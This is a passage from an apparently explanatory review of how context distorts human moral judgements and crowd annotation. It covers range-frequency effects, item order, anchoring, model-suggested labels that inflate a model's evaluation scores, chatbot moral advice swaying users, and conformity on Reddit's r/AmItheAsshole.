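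Another worker sees the same claim in a batch that scores 0, 40, 80, 90 and 100. The range value is still 0.4, but only one of the other four lies is milder, so the frequency value drops to 0.25 and the rating to 0.325, or 2.95 out of 7. The first worker rates the claim above the midpoint of 4 and the second rates it well below, although both have seen the mildest and the worst lie possible. If the worst lie in the first batch had scored 50, the range value would have doubled to 0.8 and the rating would have been 5.65.

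Parducci (1968) reported the same pattern with real misdeeds in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments*. His students rated the same acts more leniently in a list of mostly nasty offences than in a list of mostly trivial ones. A student may hold the same opinion of a petty theft in both lists but give it a lower number among nasty offences because the higher numbers are needed for worse acts. A model trained on the ratings could not learn to separate this change in how students use the scale from a change in their opinions.

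Earlier cases can also affect answers to yes-or-no questions. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as an ethics board and approve or reject proposals for scientific studies, which ranged from harmless through ambiguous to clearly unethical. Participants who saw fewer clearly unethical proposals as the session went on began to reject ambiguous ones of a kind they would have approved earlier.

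The frequency part of Parducci's theory would predict this drift. In a set of 100 proposals, of which 25 are harmless, 25 ambiguous and 50 clearly unethical, about 37 are milder than a typical ambiguous one. If harmless proposals replace all but 6 of the clearly unethical ones, about 81 are milder, so the same ambiguous proposal now ranks among the worst in the set.

Levari and colleagues also ran the experiment with dots that ranged from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. They did this even when they were warned, and even when they were instructed and paid to stay consistent. Guidelines that tell crowd workers to keep their standards steady are therefore unlikely to be enough. The same shift could easily happen in content moderation. If software removes the worst posts first, the people who label the rest may start to condemn borderline posts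 that they would have passed in an unfiltered batch.

Range-frequency theory explains only some of the results in this section. Throwing the switch looks worse after the footbridge case, whereas the theory predicts a contrast that would make it look better. The theory fits the apprentice case, which looked worse after a milder one, but not the captain case, which did not benefit from the comparison as the theory predicts. Perhaps people reuse a judgement when two dilemmas have nearly the same structure, and rank the cases when a list is long and varied. None of these studies tested this directly.

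### Fifty items in a row

A crowd worker who labels 50 items has no earlier items to compare the first one with. By the tenth, she has a rough idea of the range, and an unusually shocking item later on can widen it. Her early and late labels may then follow different standards, although the dataset stores them as the same measurement.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements depended on the order in which they saw the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) report that one annotator noticed something similar in her own work. She suspected that after several subjective texts in a row, she had started looking for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have. Her account fits a contrast effect, but it is one person's recollection,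 and the task was not a moral one.

At least three things could make a label depend on its position, and they leave different traces.

Comparison effects depend on the content of the earlier items. The fortieth item should get a different label after a run of cruel stories than after a run of petty ones. Reading the earlier items, even without answering them, is enough to set the range against which the worker judges the next one.

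Workers who want to be consistent may match later answers to their earlier ones. Some philosophers think this explains the trolley results, because people who see no relevant difference between the two cases give them the same verdict. Rehren and Blunden object that the experiments never tested this and that rival explanations fit the data. The asymmetry is also hard to explain this way. In the laboratory experiment with five cases, 17 of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push also rejected throwing the switch at the end. But of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached the footbridge. If a wish for consistency affected these answers, it did so mainly when people began by disapproving. It also cannot explain why judgements of the apprentice case moved *away* from those of the case before it. It may still matter when items are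 nearly identical and workers remember their recent answers.

Fatigue depends on how long a worker has been working, regardless of which cases she has seen. Tired workers read less carefully and choose the easiest answer, which adds noise and can also bias labels in one direction. Fatigue is a poor explanation for experiments with two dilemmas, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants typically answered each dilemma in under a minute when they were not made to wait. It does not fit the punishment ratings well either, because wrongness ratings from the second half of the same session did not change.

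In a session of 50 items, however, fatigue and comparison can look alike. Suppose workers mark fewer posts as hateful towards the end. They may be tired and clicking "no" because it is quicker, or they may have seen so many vicious posts that the milder ones no longer stand out. A graph of labels against position would show the same decline in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether workers at the same point in the session label the same post differently depending on what came just before it. This requires showing workers the posts in different orders and recording the order each worker saw.

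## Suggested answers: numbers, defaults and labels proposed by a model

An anchor affects a judgement more directly than earlier cases do, because it is a possible answer to the question. Earlier cases give people something to compare the next case with.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic anchoring experiment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

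Anchoring is usually strong. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average Hedges' g of 0.825 (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples). That is well above the 0.50 that McDonald and colleagues found for valence framing, and it remains large after correction for publication bias. But the effect shrank or vanished when the number was random, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, or when people saw it only incidentally. The wheel of fortune is therefore a poor model of crowd work, where a suggested label is a possible answer to the question on the screen. Relevant anchors of that kind tend to have the strongest effect.

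### Why people move towards an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman themselves explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, adjust until they reach a figure that seems plausible, and stop there. If anything from 25% to 45% seems plausible, someone who starts at 10% will stop at 25% and someone who starts at 65% will stop at 45%. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022) cites experiments in which anchors had more effect on people who were drunk or had to keep something else in mind, which fits the idea that adjusting takes effort.

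A rival account is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of asking whether Germany's average annual temperature is higher or lower than 20°C. People consider whether it might be 20°C, remember things that fit (hot summers, perhaps), and then base their estimate on those memories. In one experiment that Soatto describes, a high anchor for the average price of a German car made people think of luxury brands, and a low one made them think of mass-market brands. Asking people to imagine the opposite of the anchor weakened its effect.

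Third, people may treat the anchor as information. They may assume that the questioner had a reason for mentioning the number and that the right answer is probably near it. This would often be sensible, but it cannot explain why a number from a wheel of fortune also influences people's answers.

Psychologists have not settled how anchors influence answers. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor, and also treats the selective recall explanation as refuted. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* lists another explanation, in which the anchor changes how people see the response scale but not how they see the case. This resembles Parducci's explanation of why a petty theft gets a lower rating when it is listed among nasty offences.

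The information account raises a problem for moral data that the other accounts do not. A worker who accepts a suggestion because the model probably knows better may be right to do so when counting the people in a photograph. But when she is asked whether *she* thinks a lie was wrong, deferring to the model replaces her own judgement, which is what the organisers paid for.

### Fair wages and prison sentences

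Soatto gave Prolific workers in the United States a description of a common warehouse-type job, materials worker, and asked what hourly wage would be fair. To test for anchoring, he also told some of them the minimum wage. About 100 people saw each version.

| Minimum wage in the question | Average fair wage |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | $19.55 |
| "There is no minimum wage" | $19.59 |
| $5 | $15.24 |
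| $7.50 | $15.34 |
| $10 | $17.39 |
| $15 | $19.01 |
| $20 | $24.86 |

The $5 anchor lowered the average by more than $4, a d of about 0.8. The law itself does not easily explain this drop. A legal minimum of $5 rules out none of the answers that people gave without an anchor, which ranged from about $10 to $40, and people who read that there was no minimum gave the usual answers on average. The low figure may have made some participants picture a poorer place or an earlier decade, but most of the drop seems to come from the number itself.

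The $20 result looks different. The average without an anchor was already $19.55, so a pull towards $20 should have changed almost nothing, yet the average rose by more than $5. Most likely, people took $20 as the legal minimum and set a fair wage above it. If so, they were responding to a fact in the question, and the versions differed in more than framing.

Soatto also tried implausibly high minimum wages of $50 and $100, and the answers split into two groups. With the $50 anchor, one group centred on about $22 and the other on about $58. The overall average of $49.64 implies that roughly three-quarters of people were in the higher group. With the $100 anchor, the higher group centred on about $101. Even the people who mostly ignored these anchors named somewhat higher wages than people who had seen no anchor.

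An absurd anchor leaves a trace in the data. The standard deviation of the answers was $5.39 without an anchor and $20.15 with the $50 anchor, and a plot of the answers would show two peaks. The $5 anchor moved the average by more than $4 but left the standard deviation almost unchanged at $5.34, so a later user of the dataset could not tell from those answers that an anchor had been used.

Punishment is the other moral question that people often answer with a number, and much of the evidence comes from courts. *Anchoring effect* describes a study by Englich and Mussweiler in which the prosecutor's demand influenced the sentences chosen by trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. The demand may carry some information, since the prosecutor knows the case. But *The debiasing paradox* reports another experiment in which a dice roll, which carries no information, also shifted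 judges' sentences. The same review cites a meta-analysis of 45 experiments on legal decisions, in which relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. Treating the anchor as information therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

A number can act as an anchor even when it isn't presented as a suggested answer. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much compensation to award for a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on whether the claim met the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, which it plainly did. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the others.

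Researchers sometimes add an anchor on purpose. *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople* told every participant that the prosecutor wanted 13 years, because people asked for a sentence without a reference point can give extreme answers. Participants then considered whether the sentence should be longer or shorter and wrote a number between 3 and 20. This is almost the same procedure as the wheel-of-fortune experiment. It may still allow a fair comparison between judges and laypeople, provided that the prosecutor's demand influenced both groups equally. But the average sentence doesn't show how many years either group would have thought right without the demand.

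### Labels that a model fills in first

Most moral labels are words, not numbers, and the usual anchor is a label that a language model has already proposed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of such suggestions, using 410 annotators from Prolific and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators labelled themes in community conversations, mostly 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five annotators labelled each excerpt, choosing whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". A theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

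One group worked without suggestions. The others saw the labels that GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, had given the excerpt, in one of three forms:

- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags";
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- highlighting that already marked the suggested labels among the answer options.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose.

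| Workers who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% figure came from the form that highlighted the labels in advance, but all three forms had a large effect, including the one that told workers the labels came from AI. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a similar but weaker effect (65% at the three-worker threshold).

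The workers who saw suggestions do not seem to have been careless. They spent between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who saw none, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. They also felt more confident in their answers, so anyone judging quality by annotators' confidence would have mistaken the suggestions for an improvement.

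Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels as reference labels and scored GPT-4 against them. Their score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model marks 20 excerpts as being about trust, unassisted workers mark 10, and 6 excerpts are on both lists. Measured against the workers' list, the model's precision is 0.30, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.40. Suppose instead that the workers see the model's suggestions first and accept 8 more of them. Their list grows to 18 excerpts, of which the model marked 14, and F1 rises to 0.74 even though the model's labels have not changed.

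GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. On the theme of trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Unassisted workers found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of the personal motives. Workers who saw suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

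A model can easily end up being scored against its own suggestions if one team has people review its labels to save money and another team later uses the reviewed labels as ground truth. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would openly recommend this. The reviewed labels might also raise a different model's score. GPT-4's labels and Llama's matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, closer than either came to the unassisted workers' labels, so labels that have moved towards one model have probably moved towards the other.

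The lower score may not be the true one, because unassisted workers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately and, with 20 themes to keep in mind, may have missed some that GPT-4 correctly suggested. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they could not tell how much of the change came from useful reminders and how much from deference. To separate the two, a researcher would have to include suggestions known to be wrong.

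In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) included wrong suggestions in a task with objective answers. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no lasting difference to how well people handled the remaining seven tables.

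That result does not contradict the one from the labelled conversations, because Schroeder and colleagues varied whether people saw suggestions, while Beck and colleagues varied how accurate the early suggestions were. Everyone in the emissions study saw a suggestion on every screen, so the study cannot show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. It is, however, evidence against the idea that a few planted errors at the start of a session will keep annotators alert for the rest of it.

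It also shows that people caught 82% of misspelt or garbled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. A wrong moral label would usually look like a defensible reading of the case, so it would be much closer to the definition errors, which people mostly missed.

A suggestion works partly as a default, an answer that stands unless somebody changes it. People also changed suggestions less often when doing so took more effort, because they had to type in the correct value themselves. They left more errors uncorrected but also replaced fewer correct figures with wrong ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of annotators made no clear difference.

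The best predictor of performance was what people thought of AI. Those who disliked it missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Hiring sceptics could be reasonable for emissions figures, but in a moral dataset it would change whose moral views are recorded. Screening people for general susceptibility to anchors would not work. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that such measurements cannot be trusted.

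The reminder effect probably does not apply to moral verdicts. A worker can overlook one theme among 20, but she can hardly overlook whether an act was wrong when that is the only question on the screen. Some people also hold firm moral views that no tag will change. On the other hand, a worker can check a theme against the excerpt, but she has nothing comparable for checking a verdict. Scores will be inflated, as a matter of arithmetic, wherever workers accept suggestions from the model that is later scored. How readily they accept moral suggestions is an open question, but experiments with chatbots give some idea.

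### Advice on right and wrong

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answer varied with the wording of the question (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). The researchers showed people one of these answers and then asked them to judge either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Among those who judged the footbridge case and knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the man when the advice favoured the sacrifice, compared with 25% when the advice opposed it. The same text had a similar effect when the researchers attributed it to a human "moral advisor".

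Eighty percent of participants said they would have given the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read. Asking workers whether a suggestion influenced them is therefore not a useful check.

The researchers analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. These were presumably the most careful readers, so the effect in an ordinary crowd may be smaller.

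An annotation tool normally shows a label without an argument for it. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the reasons from ChatGPT's answers and left only the recommendation. With reasons, 70% approved of pushing the man after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. This 54-point gap, produced by a single sentence of advice, is slightly larger than the gap between the two wordings in the original disease problem. The researchers suspect that people welcome any way out of a painful choice. If that is right, suggested labels will have most influence on the hard cases, where human judgement is most valuable.

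Neither experiment included people who received no advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared advised participants in Japan with a separate group of 111 who received none. Without advice, 50.5% approved of throwing the switch and 22.5% of pushing the man. Advice in either direction moved judgements of the switch case, whether it came from ChatGPT or from an expert, but it had no reliable effect on the footbridge case. Inattentive participants cannot fully explain this, because they would have weakened the effect in the switch case too. The two teams used different texts and different populations, and it is not clear which difference matters. A strong influence on judgements of the footbridge case therefore cannot be assumed in every setting.

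In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 people in Japan judge both trolley cases and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their decisions. About 32% reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. No group judged the cases twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. People who were initially less confident were more likely to reverse, but trust in AI made no difference. This differs from the emissions study, where attitudes to AI mattered most, perhaps because moral dilemmas leave people more room to doubt their own answers.

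Long conversations can have effects that outlast the session. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from overall well-being. Afterwards the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules, and by slightly more in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have been repeating answers they remembered.

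Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found shifts that lasted two weeks, in a smaller study of 53 people. Their chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below. Harsh ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98, while ratings did not change after conversations with a neutral chatbot. However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, even if nobody argues with them. The average for the neutral conversations would hide this drift because it combined harsh and mild ratings. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but a comparison with equally harsh ratings after neutral conversations would be more convincing.

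A suggested label is much briefer than these conversations, so its effects may fade sooner. If they don't, a worker who spends an afternoon correcting one model's moral labels could still be influenced by them when judging cases in the next project.

None of these experiments scored a model against the judgements it had influenced, as Schroeder and colleagues did for themes. Work on preference data, in which people choose between two answers from a model, suggests why the same thing could happen there. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up these choices, too, on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A suggested label would be an unusually strong cue for such inconsistent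 annotators, much as ChatGPT's arguments most affected people who were unsure.

Shared cues also make agreement less informative. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that conditions common to all raters can make their answers correlate, so a large group provides only as much evidence as a smaller independent one. If five workers see the same highlighted label and all choose it, they may have accepted the model's suggestion because they had no strong reason to object, rather than reached the same judgement independently.

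The simplest precaution is to hide the model's answers from the annotators. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), a language model labelled 229 acts by how good or bad they were, and three people then judged the same acts on forms that showed no model output. The model's labels matched the median human rating on 18 of the 20 acts that the study used as fixed reference points. Because the annotators could not see the labels, this match is evidence that the model and the people judged alike. It would have been much weaker evidence if the forms had displayed the model's answers and asked for corrections.

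## Seeing how other people judged

A visitor to a public voting site may see hundreds of opinions, while a worker shown a suggested label sees only one. Much of the evidence on these social cues concerns r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum has about 2.8 million visitors a week, and several moral datasets consist of its stories and verdicts.

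### How Reddit reaches a verdict

Commenters judge a story with a standard abbreviation. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the person who posted it, and NTA clears them. ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everybody involved, NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody, and INFO asks for more details. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, explain that a label counts only if the comment replies directly to the post.

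Other users then vote on the comments. Under the forum's rules, users should upvote judgements they agree with and downvote only spam, harassment and irrelevant remarks. After 18 hours, the forum's software works out the verdict and displays it beside the story's title. It does this only once, so later comments cannot change the result.

Published accounts differ on how the software calculates the verdict. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, write that it adds up the upvotes for all the comments with each label. According to *Morality in The Mundane* (2022), it takes the label of the comment with the most votes. Suppose one NTA comment has 900 votes and three YTA comments have 500 each. The verdict is YTA if the software adds up the votes (1,500 to 900) and NTA if it takes the top comment. The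 top-comment account fits better with the forum's reputation badges, which show how often a user's judgement has been the most upvoted comment. If that account is right, a verdict is not really a poll, because a single comment can win by being funny, well argued or early.

Nobody can see the official verdict during the first 18 hours, but anyone can read the comments and their labels. Reddit moderators can temporarily hide vote counts and shuffle comments, which stops early voters from following the tally, but they can still see which way the comments lean. Once the scores are visible, popular comments usually appear at the top, so people who read only the first few mostly see the leading side. Chen and colleagues measured opinion by counting comments instead of votes, partly because voters tend to follow the majority. The comments are not fully independent either, since commenters can read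 what others have written before they judge.

### What a display of opinion does to a judgement

To find out how much such information changes people's minds, Chen and colleagues took 135 of the forum's stories and counted the 54,827 judgements commenters had given. They combined YTA and ESH into "at fault", and NTA and NAH into "not at fault". They deliberately chose mostly divisive stories, including 105 in which the smaller side had between 30% and 50% of the judgements. They also used a language model to rate how certain each commenter sounded, and from these ratings calculated the share of each side that seemed sure of its verdict.

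The researchers then recruited 2,159 people through Prolific to judge two stories each. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it on a four-point scale. Depending on their randomly assigned group, they then saw how Reddit users had split, how certain each side was, or both. The display used percentages, short captions and rows of small human figures, with no arguments for either side. A control group picked a topic for the story instead. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence rating again.

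Chen and colleagues called a judgement "weakened" if the participant switched verdict or became less confident in the same one, and "strengthened" if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. People who started at the top of the confidence scale could not become more confident, so the last column of the table excludes them.

| What participants saw | Weakened | Switched verdict (part of weakened) | Strengthened |
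|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| The split of opinion | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Each side's certainty | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

In the control group, 3.2% of people changed their verdict within minutes without learning anything about other people's views. Seeing how other people's verdicts were split raised the switching rate by a further 5.7 percentage points.

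People who learned they were in the minority weakened their judgements more often than people in the majority (27.3% against 7.9%). These rates imply that about 41% of the judgements in that group started in Reddit's minority. If switches made up the same share of weakened judgements on both sides, roughly 6 in every 100 judgements would have moved to Reddit's majority and 2 to 3 away from it, raising agreement with Reddit from about 59% to 63%.

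A rise of 4 points is modest, but it came from one look at one display. On a live site, each shifted vote changes the tally that the next visitor sees, which is how herding builds up. Chen's participants had also committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's. A visitor who sees the tally first has no earlier answer to defend, so the effect on a voting site could be larger.

### Confident allies and confident opponents

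When participants saw only how certain Reddit users were, they responded to certainty on both sides. For each ten-point rise in certainty among users who agreed with the participant, the odds of the participant weakening their judgement fell by about 22%. The same rise among users who disagreed increased the odds by about 23%. When participants also saw how users were split, certainty among those who agreed still lowered the odds, by about 15%, but certainty among those who disagreed raised them by only 5%, which could easily be chance.

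Chen and colleagues think this asymmetry could have good or bad effects, because confident allies might help a minority hold on to a sound judgement or protect a mistaken one from correction. But the asymmetry is not firmly established. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ in strength by about 1.7 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about 2. A direct comparison also gives little support to the idea that confident allies help minorities hold on to their judgements. Among participants who could see that they were in the minority, 18.1% weakened when their side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3% when it was less certain.

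The type of display people saw was chosen at random, but each side's certainty depended on the story and on the participant's first verdict. Other features of the stories could therefore explain part of the pattern. For example, on stories with a clear majority, the majority usually sounded more certain, so participants might have taken confident opponents as a sign of being in the minority. They would no longer need this clue once the split was on the screen. This would explain why opponents' certainty lost most of its influence, but not why allies' certainty kept so much of it.

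Participants' explanations are consistent with the asymmetry but don't show what caused it. When participants saw both kinds of information, 29% of the written comments mentioned the split, 10% mentioned how certain the people who agreed with them were, and 5% mentioned how certain those who disagreed were. Some people denied being influenced ("I'm not swayed by other people's opinions"), and they nearly always kept their original judgement. But the comments were optional, and the chatbot experiments suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

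### Why late comments do not follow the verdict

Goglia and colleagues studied 6,366 threads on r/AmItheAsshole to see whether learning the majority view attracts people to it. They concluded that comments did not move towards the verdict once it appeared. They describe the behaviour they found as anti-conformity, meaning that people diverge from the majority after learning what it is, but their detailed results are more mixed.

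Their measure of disagreement was entropy, which depends on how evenly the judgements in a thread are spread over the four labels:

H = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

Here p(j) is the share of judgements with label j. After rescaling, H is 0 if everyone gives the same label and 1 if all four labels are equally common. A thread with 80% NTA, 10% YTA and 5% each of ESH and NAH scores about 0.5. On average, disagreement stayed level after the verdict. It should have fallen if newcomers had been joining the majority.

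This is weak evidence against conformity. The researchers recalculated entropy for the whole thread each time a comment arrived, so late commenters could all conform and hardly change it. For example, if 700 of the first 1,000 judgements are NTA and the next 50 are all NTA, the share of NTA rises only from 70% to 71.4%.

Goglia and colleagues therefore also compared comments from the 12 hours before the verdict with those from the 12 hours after, using the 4,695 threads that were still active enough. When the verdict was YTA or NTA, newcomers gave that label slightly more often than earlier commenters had, which looks like conformity. When it was ESH or NAH, they gave it less often. ESH and NAH were uncommon labels even before the verdict, so someone who disagreed with one of these verdicts was not necessarily disagreeing with most of the commenters.

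The clearest change was that fewer comments included a label. About half had none to begin with, and that share rose after every kind of verdict, probably because labels no longer counted. This lowers the share of comments supporting the majority even if opinion stays the same. For example, if the number of labelled comments in every 100 falls from 50 to 40, and the number labelled NTA falls from 40 to 32, support drops from 40% to 32% of all comments, although four in five labels are still NTA.

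An even simpler reason why Goglia and colleagues might miss an effect that Chen and colleagues found is that Reddit users choose whether to comment. Chen's participants judged the same story twice, whereas only 1% of Reddit users gave another judgement after the verdict, so nearly everyone who judged late was new. Suppose 100 people read a story after an NTA verdict, and 80 of them agree with it. If one in ten of those who agree comments, and four in ten of those who disagree, each side will contribute 8 comments. These later comments will look evenly divided even though nobody has changed their mind. People who disagree could plausibly be keener to comment, since those who agree can see that others have already made their point.

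Late commenters and people who arrived shortly before the verdict had probably both seen the leading comments. If readers conform to those comments, much of the conformity will have happened before the 18-hour mark, and comparing comments from before and after it will miss that effect. The threads with enough late comments to analyse may also have been unusually popular or contentious.

Goglia and colleagues suggest that people feel less need for approval when they are anonymous. That may be true, but Chen's participants were also anonymous and still moved towards the majority. Self-selection is a more convincing explanation, and Goglia and colleagues list it among their limitations, along with Reddit's ordering of comments. They also say that their results do not show that the verdict caused the later judgements.

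Chen's experiment is better evidence on whether social cues change people's judgements, because it randomly assigned what participants saw and required everyone to answer. The Reddit study is more useful for describing the data that a site produces. Anyone who collects labels from r/AmItheAsshole should expect the labels posted after the verdict to come from a different mix of people than the earlier ones.

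### Votes that attract votes

An experiment on a live site can avoid part of this problem by randomly choosing which comments look popular. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this on an unnamed, Reddit-like news site where readers rate one another's comments. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

"Social Influence Bias: A Randomized Experiment" describes a study in which researchers randomly raised the ratings of some comments, lowered those of others, and left the rest alone. The next viewer of a raised comment was 32% more likely to rate it positively than the next viewer of an untouched one. This is a relative increase, such as from 10% of viewers to 13.2%. The advantage grew as more people voted, and the raised comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average than those of untouched comments.

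Comments whose ratings had been lowered attracted some extra negative votes, but these were outweighed by positive votes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, pointed out that users of the site may simply have been inclined to vote positively. If so, the asymmetry between raised and lowered ratings might not appear on a site where people are quicker to condemn.

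Herding also varied by subject, appearing for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. The votes were not moral verdicts, and a reader can upvote a comment for its jokes or information without agreeing with it. The experiment is still relevant to r/AmItheAsshole because votes on comments decide the verdict there. An early upvote on a YTA comment could help it reach the top and so influence the forum's verdict on the person in the story.

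Changes in opinion were only part of the cause. Muchnik and colleagues found that raising or lowering a comment's rating attracted more voters, and that the site's users tended to vote positively anyway. Extra voters can therefore raise a rating even if nobody's opinion of the comment has improved.

### Answering in front of other people

Psychologists have studied conformity in a more personal setting since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors gave an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about a third of the trials. Later researchers replaced the lines with moral questions. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) reviews this work and adds an experiment.

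Kundu and Cummins had people judge moral dilemmas either alone or after hearing a group of actors do so, and found that judgements moved towards the group's. Lisciandra and colleagues found the same when participants answered aloud, but not when they read the actors' answers on a computer screen and typed their own. Bostyn and Roets found that participants given written information about a majority's view followed it when it favoured keeping to moral rules, but not when it favoured the best overall consequences. Perhaps, as with the "should" questions, people did not want to look cold.

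Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues tested whether people also conform on a video call. They had 120 Polish adults answer moral dilemmas aloud on Zoom, either alone or after hearing four actors answer. In eight of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies. When the actors said it was acceptable to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, 15% of participants agreed, compared with none of those who answered alone.

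Answers moved in the actors' direction in all eight dilemmas, by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the shift was statistically significant in only four. The pressure worked about equally well both ways, with an average shift of about 14 points when the actors favoured the greater good and 13 when they opposed it. Three of the four significant shifts were towards the greater good, which seems to contradict Bostyn and Roets, but significance was easier to reach where almost nobody gave the actors' answer when alone, because a few extra people then stand out. The researchers had also expected people to conform less in dilemmas that involve harming somebody directly, but found no such difference.

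In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) report much higher rates. They asked 103 students to judge in private whether the people in 20 short scenes were mainly good or mainly bad. One scene showed a woman spanking her child with a spatula over bad grades. About two weeks later, the students judged the scenes again in a room with three actors, who always gave the opposite of the student's earlier answer. The students changed their answers 43% of the time. In a virtual-reality version with 138 other students, the rate was 30% when they believed people controlled the three avatars and 26% when they believed an AI did, a difference that was not significant.

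These percentages do not isolate the effect of group pressure, because no control group judged the scenes twice without it. The researchers had picked scenes that people find ambiguous, and some students would surely have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. McNemar's test, which the researchers used, does not solve this problem. It checks whether more people switched from "good" to "bad" than from "bad" to "good", but the actors pushed each student away from their first answer, whichever it was. For a scene about a disloyal cheerleader, 56 of the 103 students changed their minds, yet the test showed no significant difference (p = 0.894), presumably because the switches in the two directions balanced.

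The gap between the results for real people and avatars is more informative, because ordinary changes of mind should affect both groups. The gap suggests that sitting in a room with three people adds at least 13 points to the rate of switching. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the students who met real actors were Polish and those who met avatars were at a British university.

### Learning, approval and turnout

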